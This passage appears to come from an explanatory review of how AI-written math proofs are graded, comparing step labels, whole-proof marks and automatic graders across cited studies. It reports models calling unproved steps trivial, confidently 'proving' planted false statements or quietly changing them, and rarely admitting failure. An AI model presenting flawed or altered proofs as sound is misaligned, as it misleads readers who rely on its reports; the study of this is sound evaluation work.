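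Zheng and colleagues found direct evidence of shared mistakes. In less than 1% of cases, mostly from the olympiad-level problems, three experts agreed that a solution had no errors even though its final answer didn't match the reference answer. Unless the reference answer was wrong, all three had missed something. The researchers discarded these solutions. A proof usually has no final answer to check, so such mistakes would go unnoticed in a collection of proofs.

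Two graders can also reject the same solution for different reasons. In Fang and colleagues' study, the annotators marked first errors at least two steps apart in about 23% of the solutions they both rejected, which is about 11% of all solutions with two annotators. Both may have found real errors, with one annotator overlooking or excusing the earlier one. Or one may have rejected the solution because of a sound step, which would still count as agreement in the accept-or-reject figure.

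Asking graders to name the first wrong step helps show whether they rejected a proof for the same reason. Two graders who name the same step have probably seen the same fault, since they are unlikely to match by chance. In Fang and colleagues' procedure, a third annotator settles every dispute about whether to accept a solution, but a dispute about the step alone requires a third opinion only if one of the annotators has low confidence in their label.

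## What does each verdict show about a model's reasoning?

Step labels show how often a model reaches the right answer through an invalid step and where its solutions first go wrong. Whole-proof marks show how often its proofs succeed and how much partial progress the failed ones contain.

### Right answers with wrong steps

The solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected came from open Qwen and Llama models, none newer than 2024. The table shows how many solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step.

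| Source of problems | Solutions with a correct answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, slightly more than half of the solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step. This share was higher on harder problems for every model, and no model did much worse than the others.

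The true shares may be higher still, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the most disputed solutions, and experts disagreed more often about flawed ones.

A model can also find the right answer but report a wrong one. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA olympiad asks for all whole numbers k with a certain property, and the answer is every even number. *Proof or Bluff?* describes a solution in which the model QwQ found that all even numbers work but gave only 2 as its final answer. The researchers blame training methods that reward a single, clearly marked answer. QwQ's average mark on the problem was 0.0, so it presumably hadn't proved what it found.

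### Correct steps and correct proofs

A model can get most of its steps right and still write almost no correct proofs. Pandit and colleagues tested three 2025 models on olympiad problems, and 58% of the models' steps were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no incorrect step.

Longer proofs have more chances to fail. If every step had a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a ten-step proof would be entirely correct only 35% of the time. With a 99% chance per step, this would rise to 90%.

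The number of fully correct proofs also depends on how the wrong steps are spread. Suppose two models each write ten proofs of ten steps, and each makes 20 wrong steps. If one model's wrong steps are all in two proofs, its other eight proofs are correct. If the other model makes two in every proof, none of its proofs are correct, even though both models got 80% of their steps right. This may partly explain why GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest shares of correct steps in the study, but GPT-5 had a clearer lead in fully correct solutions.

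The share of correct steps also depends on how graders mark steps that rely on an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues don't allow error carried forward, so one mistake can cause many steps to be marked incorrect. If a ten-step proof has a slip in step 3 and every later step relies on it, eight steps are marked incorrect and the proof scores 20%. With the same slip in step 9, it would score 80%. If graders allowed error carried forward, only the slip would be marked incorrect, and both versions would score 90%.

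Pandit and colleagues' annotators labeled 780 steps incorrect across 200 solutions, at least 4 of which had no errors. The flawed solutions therefore averaged about four or more incorrect steps, some of which may only have inherited an earlier mistake. A model that makes its mistakes early, or writes many more steps after them, will look worse by this count than one that makes the same number of mistakes near the end.

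### Where errors fall

Zheng and colleagues counted only the first error in each solution and found many near the start. Pandit and colleagues counted every incorrect step and found that errors tended to come in the middle, after a few correct steps. Because the two groups counted errors differently, their findings are less contradictory than they seem.

Suppose three solutions have six steps each, with first errors in steps 2, 3 and 4, and every later step depends on the error.

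| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First errors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All incorrect steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Counting all incorrect steps makes errors seem to occur later in the solution. In a real dataset, many solutions are short, so the error counts peak at middle step numbers and then fall.

Calling an error "early" is also less informative when solutions are short. Many of the first errors in the flawed GSM8K solutions fell in steps 0 to 3, but those solutions averaged 5.3 steps, so these four steps make up about three quarters of a typical one.

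First errors would cluster near the start even if every step were equally risky. If each step in 100 long solutions has a 20% chance of failing when all the earlier steps are correct, about 20 solutions will fail at step 1, 16 of the remaining 80 at step 2, and 13 of the remaining 64 at step 3. To find which part of a proof is hardest for a model, researchers should divide the number of first errors at each step by the number of solutions that were correct up to that step.

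### Final answers and complete proofs

Whole-proof verdicts also show that a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. *The Open Proof Corpus* includes 112 problems from four 2025 competitions that ask only for a final answer. The researchers kept model solutions with correct answers, and judges decided whether the reasoning would pass as a proof.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini had similar final-answer accuracy. But also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

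The judges could pass a proof with a small mistake, so the drop would probably have been larger if one wrong step had been enough to fail a proof. The results are therefore hard to compare with those of Zheng and colleagues, whose experts applied a stricter standard to older models.

Pass rates also depend heavily on the problems. In the corpus, the best model on the Irish olympiad passed 92% of the time, but the best model on the IMO Shortlist, a list of candidate problems for the IMO, passed only 18% of the time. The researchers chose competitions aiming for a pass rate of about 50%, so the overall rate of 43% partly reflects that choice.

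### Mostly high and low marks

The 0 to 7 scale can give credit for half a proof, but models have rarely earned such marks. An average near the middle of the scale can come from a mix of perfect and worthless proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.5 on Problem 4 of the 2025 USA olympiad, and two 7s and two 0s would give the same average.

The published figures suggest that something close to this happened. The 11 models' averages on Problem 4 imply a total of about 66 points over 44 attempts, 9 of which were correct. If each correct solution earned 6 or 7 points, those 9 earned 54 to 63 points, leaving 3 to 12 for the other 35 attempts. Grok 3 averaged 2.0 on Problem 1, but one of its four attempts earned a perfect 7, so the other three earned about one point between them.

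On the other four problems, the average mark across all models was less than 0.1 out of 7. *RefGrader* (2025), a study of automatic proof grading, also notes that marks from 2 to 6 were less common in both of its datasets.

This may be partly because an olympiad problem often depends on one idea, and marking schemes give little credit to a proof that misses it.

By 2026, the strongest models had moved to the top of the scale. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports these averages for the 2026 USA olympiad:

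| Model | Average mark |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% |

The best average on the 2025 olympiad in *Proof or Bluff?* was 30%. MathArena normally runs each model four times, which makes 24 proofs and a maximum of 168 points. If it did so here, GPT-5.5's 98.2% means it lost 3 points, so between 21 and 23 of its proofs were perfect. Claude Opus 4.6's 47.0% corresponds to 79 points, which could mean 11 perfect proofs and little else, or 24 proofs that each earned about half the points. Readers can therefore infer much more about the individual proofs from an average near either end of the scale than from one in the middle.

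Automatic graders proposed the 2026 marks, and human reviewers checked them. Many solutions to the two geometry problems contained pages of algebra, so for those problems the reviewers assumed that the automatic graders had found every relevant fault. Any error that all the graders missed would have left the mark too high.

These 2026 figures are whole-proof marks, so they don't measure how often the models' steps are wrong. A model with nearly perfect marks must make few serious mistakes on these problems, but it may still make small ones that graders don't penalize.

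### How proofs fail

A mark of 0 doesn't show what went wrong, so the judges for *Proof or Bluff?* also sorted the first failure in each solution into one of four categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logic | Claude 3.7 proves a claim for one index and then asserts it for every index |
| Assumption | o3-mini assumes, without stating it, that a point lies outside a circle, which is wrong |
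| Creativity | o3-mini argues that Bob wins a two-player game in which Alice has a winning strategy |
| Algebra or arithmetic | DeepSeek-R1 calculates a sum incorrectly |

Logic errors were the most common. Models also called important steps trivial and often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. They were generally good at calculation, although the original DeepSeek-R1 made more algebra and arithmetic errors than the others. Knowing which errors a model makes is useful to anyone trying to improve it, but the marks barely distinguish these errors because most of the solutions scored close to 0.

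Some categories of error are easier to locate than others. A judge can point to the line with a wrong sum, but a proof that follows a poor strategy may have no invalid step to point to.

The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* gave only pass or fail verdicts, but their comments and highlighted sentences revealed several patterns. In one solution, DeepSeek-R1 shows that a quantity is at least 3 − S/3 and that S is at least 3, and concludes that the quantity is at least 2. This is backwards, because a larger S lowers the bound. If S is 6, the bound is 1. In a geometry proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly notes that the sides PB and PD of a triangle are equal, but then picks the wrong pair of equal angles.

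Gemini 2.5 Pro also cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO Shortlist in more than 15 solutions, often for problems that had nothing to do with geometry. It did this where it seemed to be stuck. A judge would see the bad citation in a single proof, but would have to compare many proofs to see that it was a habit.

Models admitted that they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the corpus, and o3 wrote all but five of these. A model that writes "I could not prove this claim" may get the same mark and the same first-error label as one that calls the claim obvious, but the second is more likely to mislead a reader.

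*Beyond Benchmarks* tested this more directly in 2026. The researchers took results from recent papers, changed them into plausible but false statements, and asked models to prove them. A model got no points for "proving" the false statement, some for changing it without saying so, and more for recognising the problem. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 37.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.5%. GPT-5.4 had scored 95.2% on the USA olympiad, so high marks for proving true statements don't show that a model will notice when a statement is false.

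Asking the models to try to prove the statement suggests that it is true, so the test is a good measure of whether a model resists a false premise, but not of whether it could find the error if asked to look for it.

### Converting step labels into marks

Step labels can be turned into a strict pass or fail by passing a proof only if every step is correct. Graders also have to check that the proof reaches its goal, because otherwise a proof that stops too early could pass.

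A first-error label can't be turned into a mark from 0 to 7, because the position of an error shows neither how serious it is nor how much the proof achieves. Here is a short proof that the product of four consecutive whole numbers, plus 1, is always a square:

1. n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) = (n² + 3n)(n² + 3n + 3).
2. Let m = n² + 3n, so the product is m(m + 2).
3. Adding 1 gives m² + 2m + 1.
4. This equals (m + 1)², which is a square.

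The last 3 in step 1 should be a 2. Step 2 uses the correct value, so the mistake is only a typo, and a grader would probably give 6 or even 7.

Another example is a proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. Steps 1 to 9 check the first nine such primes, from 5 = 1 + 4 to 73 = 9 + 64. Step 10 states that the same is true of all the others. This is a famous theorem, but the proof contains no argument for it, so a grader would probably give the proof 0 or 1.

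| | Four consecutive numbers | Sum of two squares |
|---|---|---|
| First error | Step 1 of 4 | Step 10 of 10 |
| Share of steps correct | 75% | 90% |
| Strict verdict | Fail | Fail |
| Plausible mark | 6 | 0 or 1 |

The worse proof has the later first error and the higher share of correct steps.

Graders can turn step labels into a mark if a marking scheme assigns points to each step. The proof that 30 divides n⁵ − n has four steps, worth 1, 2, 3 and 1 points under the scheme given earlier, and its error is in step 3. If graders allow error carried forward, step 4 keeps its point and the total is 4. Otherwise, the total is 3. A grader who deducts points from full marks might instead award 6, because that grader can consider how serious the error is, which "correct" and "incorrect" labels don't record.

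### Converting marks into step labels

Inferring the first wrong step from a mark is harder. A mark of 7 suggests that the proof has no serious error, but a forgiving grader may have overlooked a small one. Any lower mark shows that something is wrong or missing, but not where.

Even with a marking scheme, the total alone may not show which parts of a proof are missing. The scheme for the olympiad problem about digits in base 2n, for example, has four parts, worth 1, 3, 2 and 1 points. A total of 4 could mean that the proof earned the points for the first two parts and then stopped, or that it earned all the points except those for the 3-point part, leaving a gap in the middle.

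The judges for *Proof or Bluff?* avoided this problem by recording the points for each part with a short explanation. These records usually narrow the error down to one part of the argument, but a part may cover several steps, or a proof may use a method that the marking scheme doesn't include.

### Records that combine both

Neither verdict can replace the other, so several studies record more than one kind of information. The table includes both what people recorded and what researchers asked automatic graders to produce.

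| Record | Location | Severity | Kind of error | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof or Bluff?* | Notes on the first failure | Points for each part of the scheme | Four categories | 0 to 7 |
| *The Open Proof Corpus* | Highlighted sentences, if the judge adds them | Not separate | Written reason | Pass or fail |
| Kong and colleagues | First fatal error and any recoverable ones before it | Fatal or recoverable | Written comment | Follows from the labels |
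| Ai and colleagues | Every step | None | Seven categories and an explanation | None |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Parts of the scheme | Points earned and deducted | Not separate | 0 to 7 |

Ai and colleagues record the most detail about individual steps. Their annotators label each step correct or incorrect, and give every incorrect step an error type and an explanation. The error types include reasoning errors, calculation errors, gaps in knowledge and misread questions. Reasoning errors were the most common type in these solutions to mathematics and science problems, and made up an even larger share of the errors on competition problems. However, the annotations don't show whether an error ruins a solution or is quick to fix.

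*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of how to evaluate research-level mathematics, includes a prompt that requires an automatic grader to give a mark from 0 to 7, an assessment that refers to specific lines, and a list of errors. The list must be empty if the mark is 7, which is a useful consistency check. But the grader doesn't have to report how many points it deducted for each error, so a reader who sees a mark of 4 and three errors can't tell which error lowered the mark most.

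*RefGrader* requires the automatic grader to go through the proof step by step and find all the errors before it gives a mark. A grader that chose the mark first might look only for errors that justify it, although asking for the errors first doesn't guarantee that those errors determine the mark.

A fuller record for the proof about n⁵ − n could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Step 3 |
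| Error | Checks five values and states that the pattern continues |
| Type | Gap; the claim is true |
| Severity | One sentence would repair it |
| Later steps affected | Step 4 |
| Points lost | 1 |
| Mark | 6 |

From this record, a researcher can identify the first error and tell that the proof fails under strict grading but passes with any pass mark up to 6. If another grader gives the proof 4, the researcher could compare the entries and see that the graders differ only on severity. Filling in the extra fields takes time, but most of the work is understanding the proof, which a careful grader has to do anyway.

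### The written proof and the computation behind it

Step labels and whole-proof marks both apply to the text of a proof, which may not reflect how the model arrived at it. Many models produce long working before they write their answer. The judges for *Proof or Bluff?* saw only the finished solutions, not this working. A model may have tried ten approaches and written up one, or found the conclusion first and then looked for an argument to support it.

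Graders may not see the model's own wording. For the 2026 USA olympiad, MathArena had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rewrite every proof in a standard format before the automatic graders marked it. The researchers checked that Gemini followed their instructions to keep the mathematics unchanged. The rewriting makes the marks depend less on presentation, but it moves the graded text one step further from the process that produced the proof.

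A model can also produce a perfect proof from memory. Most of the problems in *The Open Proof Corpus* are public, so models may have seen their solutions in training. The models did worse on famous competitions, whose solutions are easy to find online, than on less widely known ones. This suggests that difficulty mattered more than memory, but doesn't rule out that they remembered some proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* reduced this risk by testing most of its models within hours of the problems' release.

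A first-error label is similarly limited, because it shows only where the text first fails. The model may have gone wrong much earlier, when it chose a strategy that couldn't work. If a step is missing, the model may have worked it out without writing it down, or may never have had an argument for it. Asking the model to fill the gap would show whether it can supply the argument now, but not whether it had one when it wrote the proof.

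## Do automatic graders judge steps or whole proofs better?

Automatic graders, like human ones, are better at judging whether a proof is wrong than at finding its first wrong step. The clearest evidence comes from tests in which the same graders did both tasks on the same solutions.

### Three tasks on the same solutions

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 automatic graders on their 200 solutions to competition problems. In the step task, the grader labels every step. In the response task, those labels are combined into one verdict, and the solution passes only if every step passes. In the first-error task, the grader reports only the index of the first wrong step, if there is one.

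The scores are balanced F1, calculated as 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of correct items that a grader passes and b is the share of incorrect items that it fails. The result stays close to the lower of the two shares, so a grader can't score well by giving everything the same verdict. Llama-3.3-70B passed about 98% of the correct steps but failed only about 10% of the incorrect ones. Its balanced F1 was therefore 18%, compared with an ordinary average of 54%.

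| Grader | Whole response | Every step | First error, direct question | First error, from step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 63.9 | 53.1 | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 35.5 | – | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 18.4 | 2.5 | 7.3 |

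Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a process reward model, which scores steps and can't answer questions, so the first step it scores below a threshold counts as its prediction of the first error.

The response task is the most forgiving because a grader can fail a response for the wrong reason. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects step 2 of the divisibility proof and accepts the false rule in step 4. Its verdict on the response is still right, although it would name the wrong step if asked to locate the error.

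Pandit and colleagues also report the plain average of a and b. The two averages together determine a and b, and imply that 42 of the 200 responses were correct and 158 were flawed. The graders' step labels then gave these results:

| Grader | Correct responses passed (of 42) | Flawed responses failed (of 158) | First error matches the human label (of 158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 148 | 107 |
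| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 143 | 81 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 37 | 126 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 93 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41 | 26 | 6 |

When GPT-5 correctly marked a response as failing, it picked the same first error as the annotators 72% of the time. The figure was 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Most of the stronger graders scored higher on the first-error task when they labeled every step than when they named the error directly. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labeling makes a model inspect each step more closely. But by the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't find more errors this way. It named the right step in 83 flawed responses when it answered directly and in 81 when it labeled every step. Its score rose because it passed 34 of the correct responses instead of 22. Seed-OSS-36B became more lenient when it labeled every step, and it found 32 first errors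 instead of 48. GPT-5 improved on both correct and flawed responses.

None of these graders gave a separate verdict on the whole response, so the results don't show how well they would do if they only had to pass or fail a proof.

### Why weak graders pass nearly every step

Weaker graders mark fewer incorrect steps wrong, and the weakest pass almost everything. Pandit and colleagues note that graders rank roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that checking a proof takes some of that ability. A model that can't work out whether a claim is true must rely mostly on how the step reads, and an incorrect step can sound as convincing as a correct one.

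This weakness is less apparent on easier material. On the solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected, Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced F1 of 58.0 for finding the first error, compared with 2.5 here. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on those solutions and 37.3 here. Process reward models have a further handicap with proofs because they typically learn to predict whether a step can lead to a correct final answer, and many proofs have no final answer.

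Giving a grader more time to reason helps. On the step task, gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. But taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely changed that model's score.

Pandit and colleagues also had three models check their own solutions, and found that the models usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. However, a grader that passed every step would be right about all the correct steps and wrong about all the others, so the two shares would be equal. A model can do better at checking than at solving just by catching slightly more wrong steps than the number of correct steps it rejects, which doesn't make it a good grader.

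### Newer models and formal checks

The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. Wang and colleagues tested newer models on 350 olympiad-style proofs in algebra and number theory and 200 university-level proofs. The table gives each grader's binary accuracy ("verdict") and its exact accuracy, which also requires the grader to identify the first error correctly.

| Grader | Olympiad, verdict | Olympiad, exact | University, verdict | University, exact |
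|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% | 77.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 71.1% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0% | 53.7% | 76.5% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with FaithSieve | 93.7% | 81.4% | 92.5% | 84.5% |

The exact figures include correct proofs, which have no wrong step to find. Of the 197 flawed olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 rejected 189 and named the right step in 133, or 70% of those it rejected. This is close to GPT-5's 72% on the solutions from Pandit and colleagues, but the two sets aren't equally hard. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote all the proofs here, and its errors may be easier to spot. On the other hand, the researchers limited GPT-5.4's answers on the university proofs to 64 tokens (a few dozen words), which left it little room to write out its reasoning.

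FaithSieve, the system in the last row, divides a proof into small inferences and estimates how suspicious each one is. It then examines the earliest suspicious inference and a few before it. Where possible, it translates each of these into Lean, checks that the translation preserves the meaning, and tries to prove or refute it. Using FaithSieve, GPT-5.4 correctly located the error in 146 of the 189 flawed olympiad proofs it rejected, or 77%.

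FaithSieve's extra checking improved the overall verdict only by preventing wrong rejections. GPT-5.4 alone rejected 33 of the 153 correct olympiad proofs. With FaithSieve it rejected 14, but it accepted 8 flawed proofs either way. On the university proofs, wrong rejections fell from 22 to 9, while wrong acceptances rose from 4 to 6.

FaithSieve also used about 137 times as many tokens as a single direct judgment in a test on 50 problems. Its check on translations isn't reliable. Human experts judged 20 of 135 translations unfaithful, and FaithSieve had accepted 13 of those 20.

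In 2023, Tyen and colleagues used BIG-Bench Mistake, their collection of puzzle solutions, to show that models were already poor at finding a reasoning error but could correct it when told where it was. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, with its reasoning mode turned off, on 200 of these solutions, half of them flawed. It gave the exact label for only about half of the 200.

A vote over 241 of the model's answers was right 51.0% of the time, no better than the 51.6% average for a single answer. For 90 of the 200 solutions, the model gave the same answer all 241 times. Unclear labels probably aren't the main cause of these low scores, because 140 of the solutions were to arithmetic and object-tracking puzzles, on which human annotators had agreed almost perfectly.

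### How close are automatic marks to expert marks?

To give a mark from 0 to 7, a grader has to find the errors and decide how many points to deduct for each. Ospanov and colleagues compared automatic marks with expert marks on their 48 solutions to 2025 USA olympiad problems, after errors had been deliberately inserted into the solutions. Two experts who marked the same solutions agreed with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76, giving identical marks to 58% of the solutions and marks within one point to 85%.

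No model reached a kappa of 0.70 in the main comparison, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without these aids, the best was 0.53. The aids raised kappa by about 0.06 on average, but some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with them. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often made things up rather than following the reference solution.

They also tested prompts from two earlier automatic graders. Ma and colleagues developed ProofGrader, and Luong and colleagues developed ProofAutoGrader together with IMO-GradingBench, a collection of graded proofs. The table gives kappa for each prompt when the final mark is the most common of 16 attempts. It also gives the average difference from the expert mark under the ProofGrader prompt.

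| Model | ProofGrader prompt | ProofAutoGrader prompt | MABGrader | Average difference, ProofGrader prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.63 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.57 | +1.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.35 | +2.2 |

Three of the four models gave marks that were too high, by 1.3 to 2.2 points on average. This fits the leniency that Pandit and colleagues found in step grading, since a grader that misses an error doesn't deduct anything for it. The set may also be unusually hard to grade, because each solution is a correct proof with a few faults added, so most of it reads like the original.

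Ospanov and colleagues propose MABGrader, a method in which the model first writes a defence of every mark from 0 to 7. It then rates how fair each defence is, returning more often to marks that have rated well or that it has rarely examined. This considerably improved the grading of most models, but not of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose marks were already the closest to the experts'. The method requires a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't grade a proof of a new theorem. The test covered only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one grades better than another.

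Mahdavi and colleagues also tested whether these aids help when the grader gives a pass or fail instead of marks. On 429 proofs from Ma and colleagues' dataset, a marking scheme made the model GPT-OSS-120B slightly more accurate. Of the proofs it accepted, 80% were correct, compared with 74% without the scheme. On 204 proofs from 2025 competitions, a marking scheme made no clear difference.

### Does checking every step improve the verdict?

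Requiring a grader to check every step might improve its verdicts on whole proofs, because it can't skim past a weak step. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-120B on the same 429 proofs. In one version, the model judged each proof as a whole. In the other, it divided the proof into steps and judged them one at a time, and the proof passed only if every step did.

| | Whole proof | Step by step |
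|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs that were correct | 73.6% | 89.4% |
| Correct proofs that the model accepted | 78.5% | 36.4% |
| All verdicts that were right | 89.1% | 85.1% |

When the model checked every step, its acceptances were more reliable, but it rejected nearly two thirds of the correct proofs. Overall accuracy barely reflects this because only about 22% of the proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected everything would be right about 78% of the time.

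Much of the loss comes from requiring every step to pass, because a single false objection then fails a correct proof. Some objections may also have been right, since a proof that had lost one point for a small error still counted as correct.

The wording of the prompt also affects how strict a grader is, even among prompts that ask for a step-by-step check. Two of the prompts that Mahdavi and colleagues compared tell the model to check each step in order. The general one has it stop at the first error, and the stricter one has it accept a proof only if every step is "rigorously justified". With the general prompt, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 67% of the correct proofs, and 68% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With the stricter prompt, it accepted only 26% of the correct proofs, but 95% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

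Step-by-step checking did better in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026). Sun used 21 model-written proofs from FirstProof, a public challenge with research-level problems. Experts had found 11 valid and 10 invalid. A grader got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

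| Method | Valid proofs right (of 11) | Invalid proofs right (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's full method | 8 | 10 | 18 |

In Sun's full method, the model has to write a more detailed version of each step. It records which facts come from the proof and which from elsewhere, and gives a source or proof for the outside facts. If it finds a flaw, it checks again before rejecting the proof. The method caught every invalid proof but was no more accurate overall than giving the same model one sentence at a time.

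One of the valid proofs that the full method rejected shows how grading can be too strict. The proof divides by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem's stated conditions allow some of these entries to be zero, but specialists normally assume they are positive. The objection that the proof may divide by zero is correct under the stated conditions, but the experts who passed the proof had good reason to ignore it.

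This is weak evidence for checking step by step, because most of the differences amount to only one or two proofs. Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when the prompt only told it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects Gemini may have seen discussions of these public problems in training. If so, its score is little evidence of how well the prompt works. The other models may have seen them too, even though Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned the challenge.

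Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker models gain more from checking each inference. They tried a version of FaithSieve that examines each small inference in ordinary language, without Lean. On the olympiad proofs, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct verdicts from 76% to 86%, while GPT-5.4's share stayed at 88%.

### One objection in eight reviews

A grader can review the whole proof several times instead of checking each step separately. Fang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-luna review each solution eight times with a reference solution, and accepted the solution only if the model found no substantive error in any review. A single objection is therefore enough to reject a proof, as it is under the rule that every step must pass.

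Annotators rejected 8.7% of the solutions that the rule accepted. The group sizes and acceptance rates given earlier imply that annotators accepted about 18% of the solutions that the rule rejected. Many of these had only one objection, and annotators accepted most solutions with a single objection.

Allowing one objection would therefore make more of the verdicts right, but it would also let in more bad proofs:

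| Rule | Accepted solutions that are bad | Rejected solutions that are good | All verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objections in eight reviews | 8.7% | 18% | 86% |
| At most one objection | 12% | 10% | 89% |

The better rule depends on whether it is worse to accept a bad solution or reject a good one. The stricter rule rejects about 21% of good solutions. If the reviews err independently, this can happen even when each review raises a false objection only about 3% of the time.

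### The limit set by human labels

A grader's score measures how often it matches human labels, some of which are wrong or disputable. On a test set of 292 proofs from *The Open Proof Corpus*, Mahdavi and colleagues found that a majority vote over eight GPT-OSS-120B judgments matched the human verdict 87.7% of the time. Two human judges of that corpus agreed on 90.4% of proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the test set can no longer separate the strongest graders.

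However, 90.4% may not be the highest possible score. A perfect grader might match the labels on about 90% to 95% of proofs, depending on how many mistakes the judges share. A grader that scored 93% might be better than a typical judge, or might have learned to make the judges' mistakes.

A grader can score well without reading the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that fails any proof whose problem mentions a triangle, passes any other proof that contains a row of three hyphens, and fails the rest. It graded 65% of the corpus correctly, more than GPT-4.1 did. The rule worked because models were bad at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separated sections with hyphens. The position of the first wrong step is harder to guess from such clues, because they don't show where in the proof the error is.

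Automatic graders seem to locate first errors better than people do, but the available figures are not directly comparable. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 matched the human label in about 70% of the flawed proofs they rejected, while two annotators in the study by Fang and colleagues named the same step in 53% of the solutions that both rejected. The proofs were different, and so was the way they were divided into steps. Pandit and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also reviewed or discussed disputed labels before they tested any graders, which gave the graders a more consistent target to match than one annotator's first choice. A fair comparison would need a new human grader to label the same proofs.

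The comparison is more direct for marks, because Ospanov and colleagues had experts and models mark the same 48 solutions. The best automatic grader had a kappa of 0.66, below the experts' 0.76, so disagreement between experts doesn't explain the whole gap.

A grader that usually matches human verdicts can still be useless for finding correct proofs if correct proofs are rare. Mahdavi and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge 48 incorrect attempts at the two hardest problems of the 2025 USA olympiad. It rejected 41, so 85% of its verdicts were right, but all seven proofs it accepted had critical errors. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgments fixed this.

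## What happens when models are trained on each kind of verdict?

Developers train automatic graders on labels for each step or on a single label for the whole solution. They use the graders to choose the best of a model's solutions, or to reward the model during further training. Graders trained on step labels are usually better at finding errors, but results are mixed on whether using them also leads to more correct answers.

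### Two kinds of reward model

A process reward model estimates, after each step of a solution, the probability that the step is correct. Training adjusts the model so that its estimates match the step labels. An outcome reward model learns from a single label for the whole solution and gives the solution a single score.

From the divisibility proof, a process reward model would learn that steps 1 to 3 are correct and step 4 is not. An outcome reward model would learn only that the proof fails, and would need many other proofs to identify the cause. Lightman and colleagues believe this difference explains the strong results of process reward models. On hard problems, where most solutions contain an error, labeling another whole solution "incorrect" adds little information.

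To rank solutions, a process reward model's step scores have to be combined into one number. The usual methods are to multiply them, which estimates the probability that every step is correct, or to take the lowest. Suppose a model has written two solutions to the same problem:

| | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A, 4 steps | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Solution B, 20 steps | 0.97 each | 0.54 | 0.97 |

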